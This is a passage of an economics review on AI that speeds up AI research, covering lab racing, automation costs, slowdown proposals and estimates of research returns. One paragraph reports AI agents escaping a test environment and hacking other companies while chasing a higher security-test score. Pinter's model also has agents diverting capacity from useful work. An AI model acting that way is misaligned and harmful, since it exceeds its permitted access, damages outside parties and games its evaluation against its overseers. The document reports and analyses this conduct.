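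A second sector can reverse the result. If consumers want devices and software together, and device makers install more AI, devices become plentiful, software becomes relatively scarce, and the price of software rises. This makes useful work in software more rewarding, so agents there divert less of their capacity. In a numerical example, agents divert 61 per cent of capacity in one sector and 0.25 per cent in the other. An extra unit of capacity raises total diversion by 0.63 units if it goes to the first sector and lowers it by 0.02 units if it goes to the second.

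Expanding the second sector therefore benefits society, mainly through the price effect and only slightly through lower risk. Pinter varied the agents' rewards in 27 ways, and the expansion still raised welfare in 25 of them. But the reversal disappears if buyers can easily replace one product with the other, because scarcity no longer raises the software price enough. Whether AI companies overinvest can thus depend on which products their AI helps to make, even when every agent has the same kind of flaw.

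### The cost of adapting quickly

Fast progress can do harm even if AI behaves perfectly. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) fixes the eventual share of work automated at 35 per cent and varies only how quickly automation arrives. Workers who lose their jobs must go through a retraining system that can return at most 2.6 per cent of the workforce to work each year. If too many enter at once, the queue grows and some leave the labour force permanently.

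In the slower case, adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level, and 8 per cent of displaced workers leave permanently. In the faster case, it takes 4.4 years, and 26 per cent leave permanently. But faster adoption also gives society the higher productivity sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that the faster path is better overall only if automation eventually raises productivity by at least 7.2 per cent. He takes two estimates from work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries: 9.4 per cent, which would justify the faster path, and 4.1 per cent, which would not.

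The externality is the longer wait that each displaced worker imposes on the others. At the slower path's peak, this wait costs the others the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, in addition to the 1.22 years that the displaced worker loses. Five years later, the cost to others has fallen to 0.46 years. Suppose an employer would gain one year of average earnings by automating a job at the peak instead of waiting five years. Waiting would be better for society because it would reduce the total cost to workers by 1.29 years of earnings, but an employer who pays none of that cost would automate at the peak.

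In Levy Yeyati's model, employers decide when to adopt AI, and the labs that develop it don't appear. A research breakthrough adds to the queue of displaced workers only if employers can use it to replace people soon afterwards. If the feedback loop mostly improves narrow capabilities, such as speeding up training code, it may have little effect on most workers. If it quickly produces broad capabilities, a lab could impose costs on workers who have never used its products.

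*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes another cost of replacing workers. People who lose their jobs spend less, which reduces demand at companies other than the one that laid them off. Each company ignores most of this lost demand when deciding how much to automate, so together they automate too much. In this model, more productive AI increases the excess automation, regardless of how the AI became more productive.

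### What AI research by AI adds

None of these harms requires AI that improves AI. Gan's hurdle depends on the number of labs, their patience and the prize, and would be the same if people did all the research. The models by Pinter and Levy Yeyati do not include AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that incentives for safety are weak because of harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and because companies that spend heavily on reducing risk are at a competitive disadvantage. Both problems would exist even if AI did not improve AI.

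The loop could still make the harms larger, most obviously by speeding up AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues point out that self-sustaining progress would probably also raise the returns to buying compute and data, so companies would invest more and move even faster. They add that rapid change could give political elites a temporary surge of power, which those elites might use to capture institutions.

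If the loop also makes a lead more valuable, κ in Gan's model would be higher. Doubling κ raises the research share from 50 to 95 per cent and the risk from 75 to 81 per cent, while halving it lowers the risk to 49 per cent. But Gan sets κ separately from the loop, so the model can't show how much the loop would raise it. Leaks could even shorten leads. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a country six months behind initially gets about four fifths of its progress from the leader's discoveries.

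The loop also makes progress easier to hide. Outsiders can often see the data centres that a lab builds or rents when it expands by buying chips, but a lab can put a new model to work on its own research without telling anyone. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when progress is easier to hide. Of the possible additions, this one seems the most specific to AI that does AI research.

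AI could also speed up safety research. In Gan's calibration, better models make capability research ten times as fast but don't speed up safety research, so it may overstate the danger of the loop. If labs learned twice as much from safety research each month, the risk at the original pace would fall from 75 to 32 per cent, but racing labs would speed up in response, which would bring the risk to 44 per cent. The loop might therefore reduce the danger overall if labs used it as much for safety as for capability.

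### Calls to slow down together

Employees of AI companies made a similar argument about competition in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026. They feared that once AI accelerated AI research, competitive pressure would prevent any company or country from slowing down alone. Willison reports 1,324 signatures by early August, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The blogger thezvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

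The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means for a slowdown, but it did not ask for a slowdown itself. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. That wording may have helped attract people who disagree about whether anyone should use those means.

A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a security test. This was a small example of one lab creating a danger that harms others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So a company can stop alone for a while, but it is less clear whether it can sustain a slower pace.

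In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each gains by not holding back, whatever the others do. In Gan's model, restraint by one lab can help a little. If one of three labs adopts the pace set by the common rule, the others cut their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is only 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. With a smaller prize, though, modest restraint by one lab would make its rivals speed up.

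Voluntary safety measures have a similar limit. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but does not restrict speed. Suppose such measures led every lab to raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its compute. In Gan's model, the labs would also raise capability research to the remaining 75 per cent, and the risk would fall only to 54 per cent. Under a common speed rule, the same safety effort would reduce the risk to 4 per cent.

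Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed binding rules that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs, and would give the government power to block risky training. He also suggested that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

The waiting period is unusual because it applies to the feedback loop itself. In the earlier example from Burtsev's formula, with a six-month cycle and a loop gain of 1.5, an initial advantage took at least 10 months to double. Waiting 60 to 90 days in every cycle would raise that minimum to about 14 or 15 months. Labs could still speed up by buying more chips, so the rule would not control the overall pace.

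David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies get rules that serve their own interests, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). For example, large labs could afford evaluators and long tests more easily than new competitors could. This objection and the case for pacing could both be right. In Gan's main case, a rule that drove out one of three labs would slow the other two, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can improve welfare in some circumstances. But neither result measures how much customers would lose to higher prices, and a lab that proposes the rules has good reason to understate that loss.

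If companies agreed on a pace, they might break competition law. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

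Gan would treat agreements on research pace and safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output, though he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. In his model, slower research frees chips to serve customers but makes customers wait longer for better models, and the model has no prices for comparing these two effects. The kind of legislation Amodei wants would at least not depend on a private agreement between competitors.

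A national limit may also backfire if a foreign rival keeps racing. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, some domestic rules reduce the risk from the leading country's labs but raise the risk worldwide, because the trailing country catches up while both countries have very capable models. A joint pause would avoid this, but each country would have to detect secret research by the other in time to respond, and they would have less time to do so as computing power grew. In Gan's numerical example, the two countries would have reason to maintain a pause for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring cost half as much.

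### Subsidies, charges and speed limits

In Gan's model, subsidizing capability research would be a mistake because labs already move too fast. A charge on all chips would do little, because each lab's supply grows regardless and only how the lab divides its chips matters. The charge would have to depend on how early a lab finishes. The racing wedge of about 8 percentage points, divided among three labs, implies that a lab should lose about 2.7 per cent of its expected payoff for each month earlier it finishes. Nobody could calculate such a charge reliably from today's evidence. A common limit on research would require less information about the prize, but each lab would still gain by secretly breaking it.

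In Pinter's two-sector example, a small charge on AI capacity in the sector with heavy diversion raises welfare, while a charge on the other sector lowers it. Charging both equally raises welfare slightly in all 27 of his variations. In the main example, a charge of 10 per cent of the average marginal cost of installing capacity brings a gain equivalent to 0.047 per cent of consumption. The model can't be used to assess a research subsidy or a speed limit, because it doesn't include research or a race.

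Levy Yeyati's results suggest charging for the displacement of workers when the queue for retraining is longest, because the externality is greatest then. A charge on compute would also fall on uses of AI that displace nobody. Limiting the speed of adoption would help only if the eventual productivity gain were too small to justify faster adoption. Adding retraining places may be the better remedy, because it lets society get the technology early while reducing the harm to workers. Doubling capacity cuts the cost that one more displaced worker imposes on others from 1.29 years of earnings to 0.31.

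Governments may also tax compute simply to raise money. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) assesses this proposal, among others. The best rate for raising money could differ greatly from the rate that corrects an externality.

Leaked knowledge has the opposite effect, leading labs to invest too little because rivals share the benefits. In the two-lab example with a loop gain of 0.6, leaks were worth 66 cents to the rival for each dollar the first lab gained. A subsidy would still be right if racing, shared danger and rapid change cost outsiders less than that, but a charge would be right if they cost more. A single subsidy or charge on all research can correct only the net effect. A government could do better by paying labs to publish safety research, which others need, while limiting how quickly they build more capable models.

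## Statistical estimates of diminishing returns and bottlenecks

The best size for any of these subsidies or charges depends on how strong the feedback loop is. The longest record of evidence on this is the past progress of software. Economists compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the effort put into them has grown. Their estimates vary a great deal depending on what they count as progress and effort.

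### Progress compared with effort

If the return to research is above one, doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles algorithmic efficiency. Progress would then accelerate if AI did all software research and better software simply meant more AI researchers.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, is the standard evidence on how research gets harder. As Cunningham and colleagues summarise it, a 1 per cent larger stock of ideas raises the rate of discovery by well under 1 per cent in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress takes ever more effort. AI could still have a strong feedback loop. Suppose 1 per cent more ideas raise the rate of discovery by 0.2 per cent, and researchers never duplicate each other's work. With a fixed team, the percentage growth in ideas would slow, but the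 return to research would still be 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25.

If ideas get harder to find, the private and social returns to research both fall. When a discovery spreads, rivals also face the harder problems that follow it, which lowers the social return a little further.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimated the return for software. Its best data, from the chess program Stockfish, gave a return of 0.825. The data elsewhere were too sparse to support firm conclusions. For reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, the 90 per cent interval ran from 0.46 to 3.67.

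Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) used evidence of this kind to argue that a strong loop was likely. Their paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They measured effort by the number of human researchers in each field and found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists their range for the return as 1 to 4. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives a range of 0.5 to 2 after allowing for scarce experimental compute, and puts the chance that software alone would sustain acceleration at about 50 per cent.

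Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort gives a reliable estimate of the return only if progress is steady. Suppose the true return is one, effort grows by 30 per cent a year and efficiency by 40 per cent. Without duplicated work, the growth rate of efficiency then falls by about a tenth each year, because research gets harder faster than effort grows. Dividing 40 by 30 gives a return of 1.33, which implies that progress will accelerate when it is actually slowing. Erdil and colleagues warn that simple division probably overstates the return for chess by a lot.

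In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) found that estimates for several fields of AI ranged from below one to above one, and they considered the data on effort and progress very imperfect. Tadepalli's October 2026 estimate is 1.07.

| Field | Return to research | Range | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
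| Linear programming (an optimisation method) | 1.1 | 0.25–3.10 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.28–6.90 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82–2.42 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Mainly the efficiency of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |

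### A second condition

Eth and Davidson studied the case where AI does all the research. Tadepalli studies the period when people still do part of it, and derives a second return that must also be above one. Higher efficiency gives a lab more AI researchers, but they can't help with tasks that are beyond their abilities. New abilities let them do those tasks, but with a fixed supply of chips, the same AI labour is spread over more work. In the long run, the rate of progress depends on whichever improves more slowly, efficiency or abilities.

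To estimate the second return, Tadepalli uses METR's measure of the longest tasks that a model can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of lengths among 96 of METR's tasks that each doubling removes about 60 per cent of the work that only people can do. Excluding the part of the trend that came from extra training compute, Tadepalli estimates the second return at 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

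Efficiency is therefore probably the tighter constraint. Both returns exceed one in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, which draw each input at random from the range of published estimates. Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of an acceleration. The model leaves out experimental compute and treats a set of timed software and research tasks as representative of all the work an AI lab does.

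Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 per cent for knowing all the other inputs together. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of more than ten, mainly because of disagreement about how much of the progress came from research.

### When compute did the work

Tadepalli gets a return of 1.07 by dividing efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year by staff growth of about 2.4-fold. This credits the staff with all the progress, although labs were also adding chips. Cunningham and colleagues assume that total research effort, with each input weighted by its share of spending, grows threefold a year. Dividing by that growth instead would lower the return to about 0.84.

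Growth in compute may also have inflated the measured progress. Suppose a new training method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 at a lab's present scale and by a factor of 20 at ten times that scale. If the lab then buys ten times as much compute, its measured efficiency doubles, even though its researchers have discovered nothing new. An AI researcher working on fixed chips could not repeat that gain.

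In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9, whereas an earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Multiplying the improvements' separate effects would have given 21.7, so testing improvements one at a time exaggerates their combined effect.

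They then trained models of different sizes using two designs, the transformer behind today's language models and the older LSTM. To reach an easy accuracy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a harder one, it needed 29 times as much. Extending these trends to the compute that developers used in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to transformers saved a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data saved another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain that they can explain. (An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930.)

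The measured rate of progress also depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. If a series of ever larger transformers all use the same efficient variant, their advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year. Their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, so measured progress against that baseline is zero.

The estimated return to research depends heavily on how progress is measured. One of the four estimates that Tadepalli pools uses the fall in the inference compute needed to reach a fixed score on a science test, about 3.2-fold a year. Dividing this by staff growth gives a return of 1.36. Another estimate counts only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale, a factor of 2.6 over eleven years, and gives a return of about 0.1. With a fixed supply of chips, a fully automated lab's progress would accelerate if the return were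 1.36 but soon fade if it were 0.1.

The low figure probably understates how much research on fixed chips can achieve. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), tiny by current standards, and small errors in the trends would change the extrapolated gains considerably. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data or include the reasoning models that appeared after 2023.

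If efficiency does depend on scale, a lab with fixed compute gains less from each further discovery, and so do its rivals, with small outsiders losing the most. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that for models trained with very little compute, better algorithms may have improved efficiency only 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give. A leaked method could therefore be very useful to another leading lab but almost useless to a university. When most recipients are small, scale dependence lowers the social return more than the private return.

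The compute needed to find improvements may also make leaks between large labs more valuable. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and check. A rival with enough chips to use such a method saves more compute by copying it than by copying a discovery that took little compute to make.

### Researchers and experiments

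Most research ideas in AI need to be tested, which requires chips. If a lab had a million AI researchers but no more compute for experiments than it has now, it would make rapid progress only if clever design could replace a lot of trial and error.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how far researchers and compute can replace each other from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They used the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a lab raises its compute per employee when pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. If it is above one, researchers and compute are substitutes, and more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below one, they are complements, and the scarcer input holds research back.

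Their first specification gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes researchers and experiments strong substitutes. Their second gave −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labs need researchers and experiments in fixed proportions.

The two results come from the same records, but the first specification counts the computation a lab buys and the second counts experiments near the largest scale. Suppose the price of computation falls by 90 per cent while the largest models come to need 100 times as much of it. An experiment on a model of the largest size then costs ten times as much as before. If labs spend a growing share of their budgets on compute over this period, they might be replacing people with computation because it has become cheap, which fits the first specification, or paying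 ever more for experiments they can't do without, which fits the second.

The data are too limited to show which of the two specifications is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each lab in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, although the second specification is meant to measure how labs choose that number. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training runs used only a tenth of its research compute that year. An error in the assumed ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it would if labs had shifted towards experiments.

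The first result also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute. When they used a different method, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make researchers and compute mild complements.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson treats researchers and experiments as complements. With an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up software progress only about 30-fold, because experiments would become the bottleneck. This ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. If researchers and experiments have equal weight, lowering the elasticity to 0.61, the value that *GATE* uses for substitution between tasks, reduces the ceiling to about threefold.

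Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms make experiments need less compute, so a lab with fixed chips could run more and more of them. This works if small experiments are enough. It fails in the second specification, where the experiments that matter are as large as the lab's best models and use a fixed share of its chips however efficient the algorithms become. The dispute therefore depends on whether labs can learn what they need from small models. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are a reason to doubt that they can, because a method that hardly helps a small model may be the one that matters most for a large one.

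AI could also relieve the shortage by designing better chips. Forethought estimates that the return to research on chip design is about 4, after adjusting for ideas getting harder to find.

A shortage of experimental compute lowers the private and social returns to AI researchers and raises both returns for the chips that run experiments. It also narrows the extra gap between private and social returns, because it weakens the feedback loops through which rivals turn a discovery into further AI improvements.

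### Limits to working in parallel

Even with plenty of chips, a lab may be unable to use all its AI researchers at once. The standard models allow for duplicated work, but they assume that doubling the researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there are. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and start again.

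AI research has similar steps. Some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and extra chips don't shorten that wait. Researchers also have to divide up the work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Trammell uses "parallelization technology" to mean anything that increases the number of researchers who can usefully work together, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Suppose a lab can run a million AI researchers but can coordinate only 100,000. Doubling the number it can run wouldn't speed up research, but better coordination could do so immediately.

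The outcome depends on how fast this technology improves. If it keeps up with the supply of AI researchers, the usual predictions hold. If it improves more slowly than that supply but faster than the technology being researched, progress accelerates more gradually. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

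This weakens the evidence from past growth only where it points towards an explosion. Trammell's model still predicts no explosion on fixed inputs if algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown. But faster improvement no longer implies an explosion, because past research teams may never have been large enough to reach the ceiling. Trammell says that hardly anyone has studied where the ceiling is or how quickly it moves.

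AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share complete records of their experiments. Trammell therefore expects a large jump, but a single jump doesn't remove the ceiling. Copies also tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

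Once a lab is at its ceiling, more AI researchers benefit neither the lab nor anyone else. Below the ceiling, the social return is likely to fall further than the private return. Copies inside one lab can read each other's results, but rival labs keep theirs secret and may pursue the same ideas if their models approach problems in similar ways. Each lab would then pay for discoveries that another was about to make. Secrecy could also become easier because, as Trammell notes, AI researchers will presumably not leave to found competitors. Fewer departures would mean fewer leaks, and so smaller spillovers from the lab's discoveries.

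### Weak links in the wider economy

Faster AI progress may still be worth little to society if other tasks limit what the economy can produce. Charles Jones (2026) calls such tasks weak links in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. (He took leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic after the paper had reached the proof stage.) Today's desktop computers are about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the 1970s, but economists are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide what goes into a matrix that they can now invert almost instantly.

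In Jones's simplest model, output depends on an easy task and a hard one, with an elasticity of substitution of a half. If the easy task accounts for a share *s* of the value of output, making that task free and unlimited multiplies output by 1/(1 − *s*). Automating tasks worth 10 per cent of output would therefore raise output by only 11 per cent, however good AI became at them.

*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, by Moll and Imas (September 2026), examines predictions that seem hard to reconcile with such a limit. Dario Amodei has suggested growth of 10 to 15 per cent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested 30 per cent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has advised people to prepare for an economy that doubles, which would mean 100 per cent growth in a year.

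Jones's formula gives a rough estimate of what these forecasts require. Suppose the economy would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI. To raise growth to 10 per cent, AI would have to make tasks worth about 7 per cent of output free and unlimited every year. After ten years, these tasks would add up to just over half of today's output. Growth of 30 per cent would require about 22 per cent of output a year, and doubling output every year would require 49 per cent.

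Nothing like this had shown up in companies' results by early 2026. A summary of Nicholas Bloom's work published by Princeton (2026) describes a survey of 6,000 executives. About 70 per cent of their firms used AI, but AI had done little for productivity or employment in the previous three years. The executives expected it to double productivity growth over the next three years. The summary also cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add only 0.5 per cent to output over a decade.

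The main reply is that AI could keep automating the weak links, the tasks that hold everything else back, in which case no fixed share *s* would limit the total gain. Jones accepts that this could happen over several decades, and thinks that growth could pass 5 per cent a year if AI eventually automated nearly all the weak links. He reports that the length of software project AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate grew from about 11 minutes of human work in mid-2024 to about 12 hours in mid-2026.

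But automation has been removing weak links for two centuries, and American income per person has still grown by about 2 per cent a year over the past 150 years, even as electricity, engines and computers spread. Jones adds that growth might have slowed without these technologies. The reply works only if automation becomes much faster than it has been, and well beyond software, because a model that can write code for 12 hours doesn't by itself shorten a clinical trial or build a power line.

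Weak links lower the social return to faster AI progress, and they may lower the AI industry's own return even more. Suppose that in Jones's model the easy task, done by AI, and the hard task, done by people, each account for half of $100 billion in output. If AI becomes twice as productive, output rises to $133 billion. But if competition forces AI companies to charge only what an extra unit of AI adds to output, their revenue falls from $50 billion to about $44 billion. The people who do the hard task earn $89 billion instead of $50 billion, because their work is now the scarce input. The industry could raise its share again by automating some of that work. Until it does, a lab that improves its model faster than its rivals will get much of its reward by taking their customers.

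## Experiments and surveys on how much AI speeds up AI researchers

The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much a lab's total research effort rises when its models become more capable. Records of past software progress can't show this, because people did nearly all of that research themselves. Experiments and surveys are more informative, but most of them compare working with AI to working without it. Suppose one model makes a lab's research 3 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the next model makes it 3.3 times as fast. A survey after the second release would report 3.3, but the loop depends on the 10 per cent gain from the first model to the second.

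### Faster tasks and faster research

Even comparing work done with AI to work done without it is difficult, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR (2026) gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a working week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Measured by how long it would have taken without AI, the academic's work that week amounts to 3.9 ordinary weeks. But nobody would have spent three weeks building that website without AI, and it may be worth little more than the four hours it took.

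Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, call such jobs "Cadillac tasks". In their model, the gain in the value of someone's work lies between the speed-up on the tasks they used to do and the speed-up on the tasks they do now. For the academic, the gain is between nothing and 3.9 times.

Time savings also apply only to the part of the work that people give to AI. METR (2026) starts from an estimate that using Claude on a task cuts the time it takes by 80 per cent, a fivefold speedup. The tasks people use Claude for have a weight of only 0.11 in the calculation, so output rises by about 0.11 × ln 5, or 17 per cent. METR thinks this is probably too high, because the calculation applies the saving to wider groups of tasks, and the jobs people give Claude may not be typical of those groups.

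Suppose that coding takes up half of researchers' time at a lab, and that AI makes them four times as fast at coding but no faster at anything else. The effect on research depends on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. The table uses a formula from Kwa (2026), a personal analysis by a METR researcher that some colleagues disagree with. The table's last column also uses researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate, cited by Kwa, that 1 per cent more labour speeds up AI research by 0.55 per cent if compute stays the same.

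| Can extra code replace other work? | Time spent coding afterwards | Code written | Researchers' output | Speed of AI research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No, research needs both in fixed proportions | 20% | 1.6 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Partly (elasticity of substitution of 1) | 50% | 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Largely (elasticity of substitution of 2) | 80% | 6.4 times | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |

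In the top row, a project that took an hour of coding and an hour of other work now takes 15 minutes of coding and an hour of other work, so researchers finish 1.6 times as many projects in the same time. In the bottom row, researchers move most of their time into coding because coding has become so productive. The same fourfold speed-up in coding makes AI research as a whole only 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast.

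The amount of code can also rise much faster than the amount of research. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the typical engineer at the company added eight times as much code per day to its codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They say this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

Kwa uses the eightfold rise in code to estimate how much researchers' overall output has grown. If they used to spend half their time coding, their output has risen by a factor of about √8, or 2.8. This estimate hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities of substitution between 0.5 and 2. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would have moved their time out of coding, so only an enormous speed-up could have produced so much code, and that speed-up would also have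 freed a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, a smaller speed-up would be enough, because researchers would now spend most of their time coding.

The weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become longer by a factor in the middle of that range, and AI speeds up writing important code less than writing unimportant code, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. It would fall further if researchers now write a lot of code they would never have written by hand. Kwa settles on about 2.5, which means AI research is 1.7 times as fast under the 0.55 rule.

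### METR's trials with software developers

A randomised trial avoids both problems if it fixes the tasks in advance. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

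Tasks took the developers 19 per cent longer with AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, with economists forecasting 39 per cent and machine-learning experts 38 per cent.

The 95 per cent interval for the slowdown ran from 2 to 39 per cent, so AI might have made almost no difference. METR (2025) regards the evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect as stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down, because even a 2 per cent slowdown is far from what they believed. The trial's conditions also didn't favour AI. The developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects had strict standards, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before.

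Those tools are now obsolete, and a later trial meant to replace the result largely failed. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer AI, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part before were 18 per cent faster with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. The 47 first-time participants were 4 per cent faster, with an interval from 15 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower.

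METR considers these figures very weak evidence, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed the work on which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to report how long each task took.

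The true speed-up was therefore probably larger than the trial found, but nobody can tell from these data by how much. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would stop them from holding back particular tasks. But METR expects that even more developers would then refuse to take part and the results would be less precise.

### What technical workers and Anthropic's staff report

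Surveys cost less than experiments and don't require anyone to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. To keep Cadillac tasks from inflating the answers, it asked about the value of people's work as well as their speed. One question was how many months respondents would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI. Another was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, their team would need to replace them.

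In METR's survey, the median worker reported producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI, depending on the question. When METR asked about speed, the median answer was 3 times. Respondents estimated that they produced 1.3 times as much value with AI in March 2025 and expected to produce 2.5 times as much in March 2027.

These answers are more careful than most self-reports, but people may still have misjudged what they would have achieved without AI. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions about value. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their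 gains.

Anthropic's staff gave higher figures. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people across its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it decided not to release generally. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. In an earlier survey, Anthropic staff reported using Claude in 60 per cent of their work and being 50 per cent more productive.

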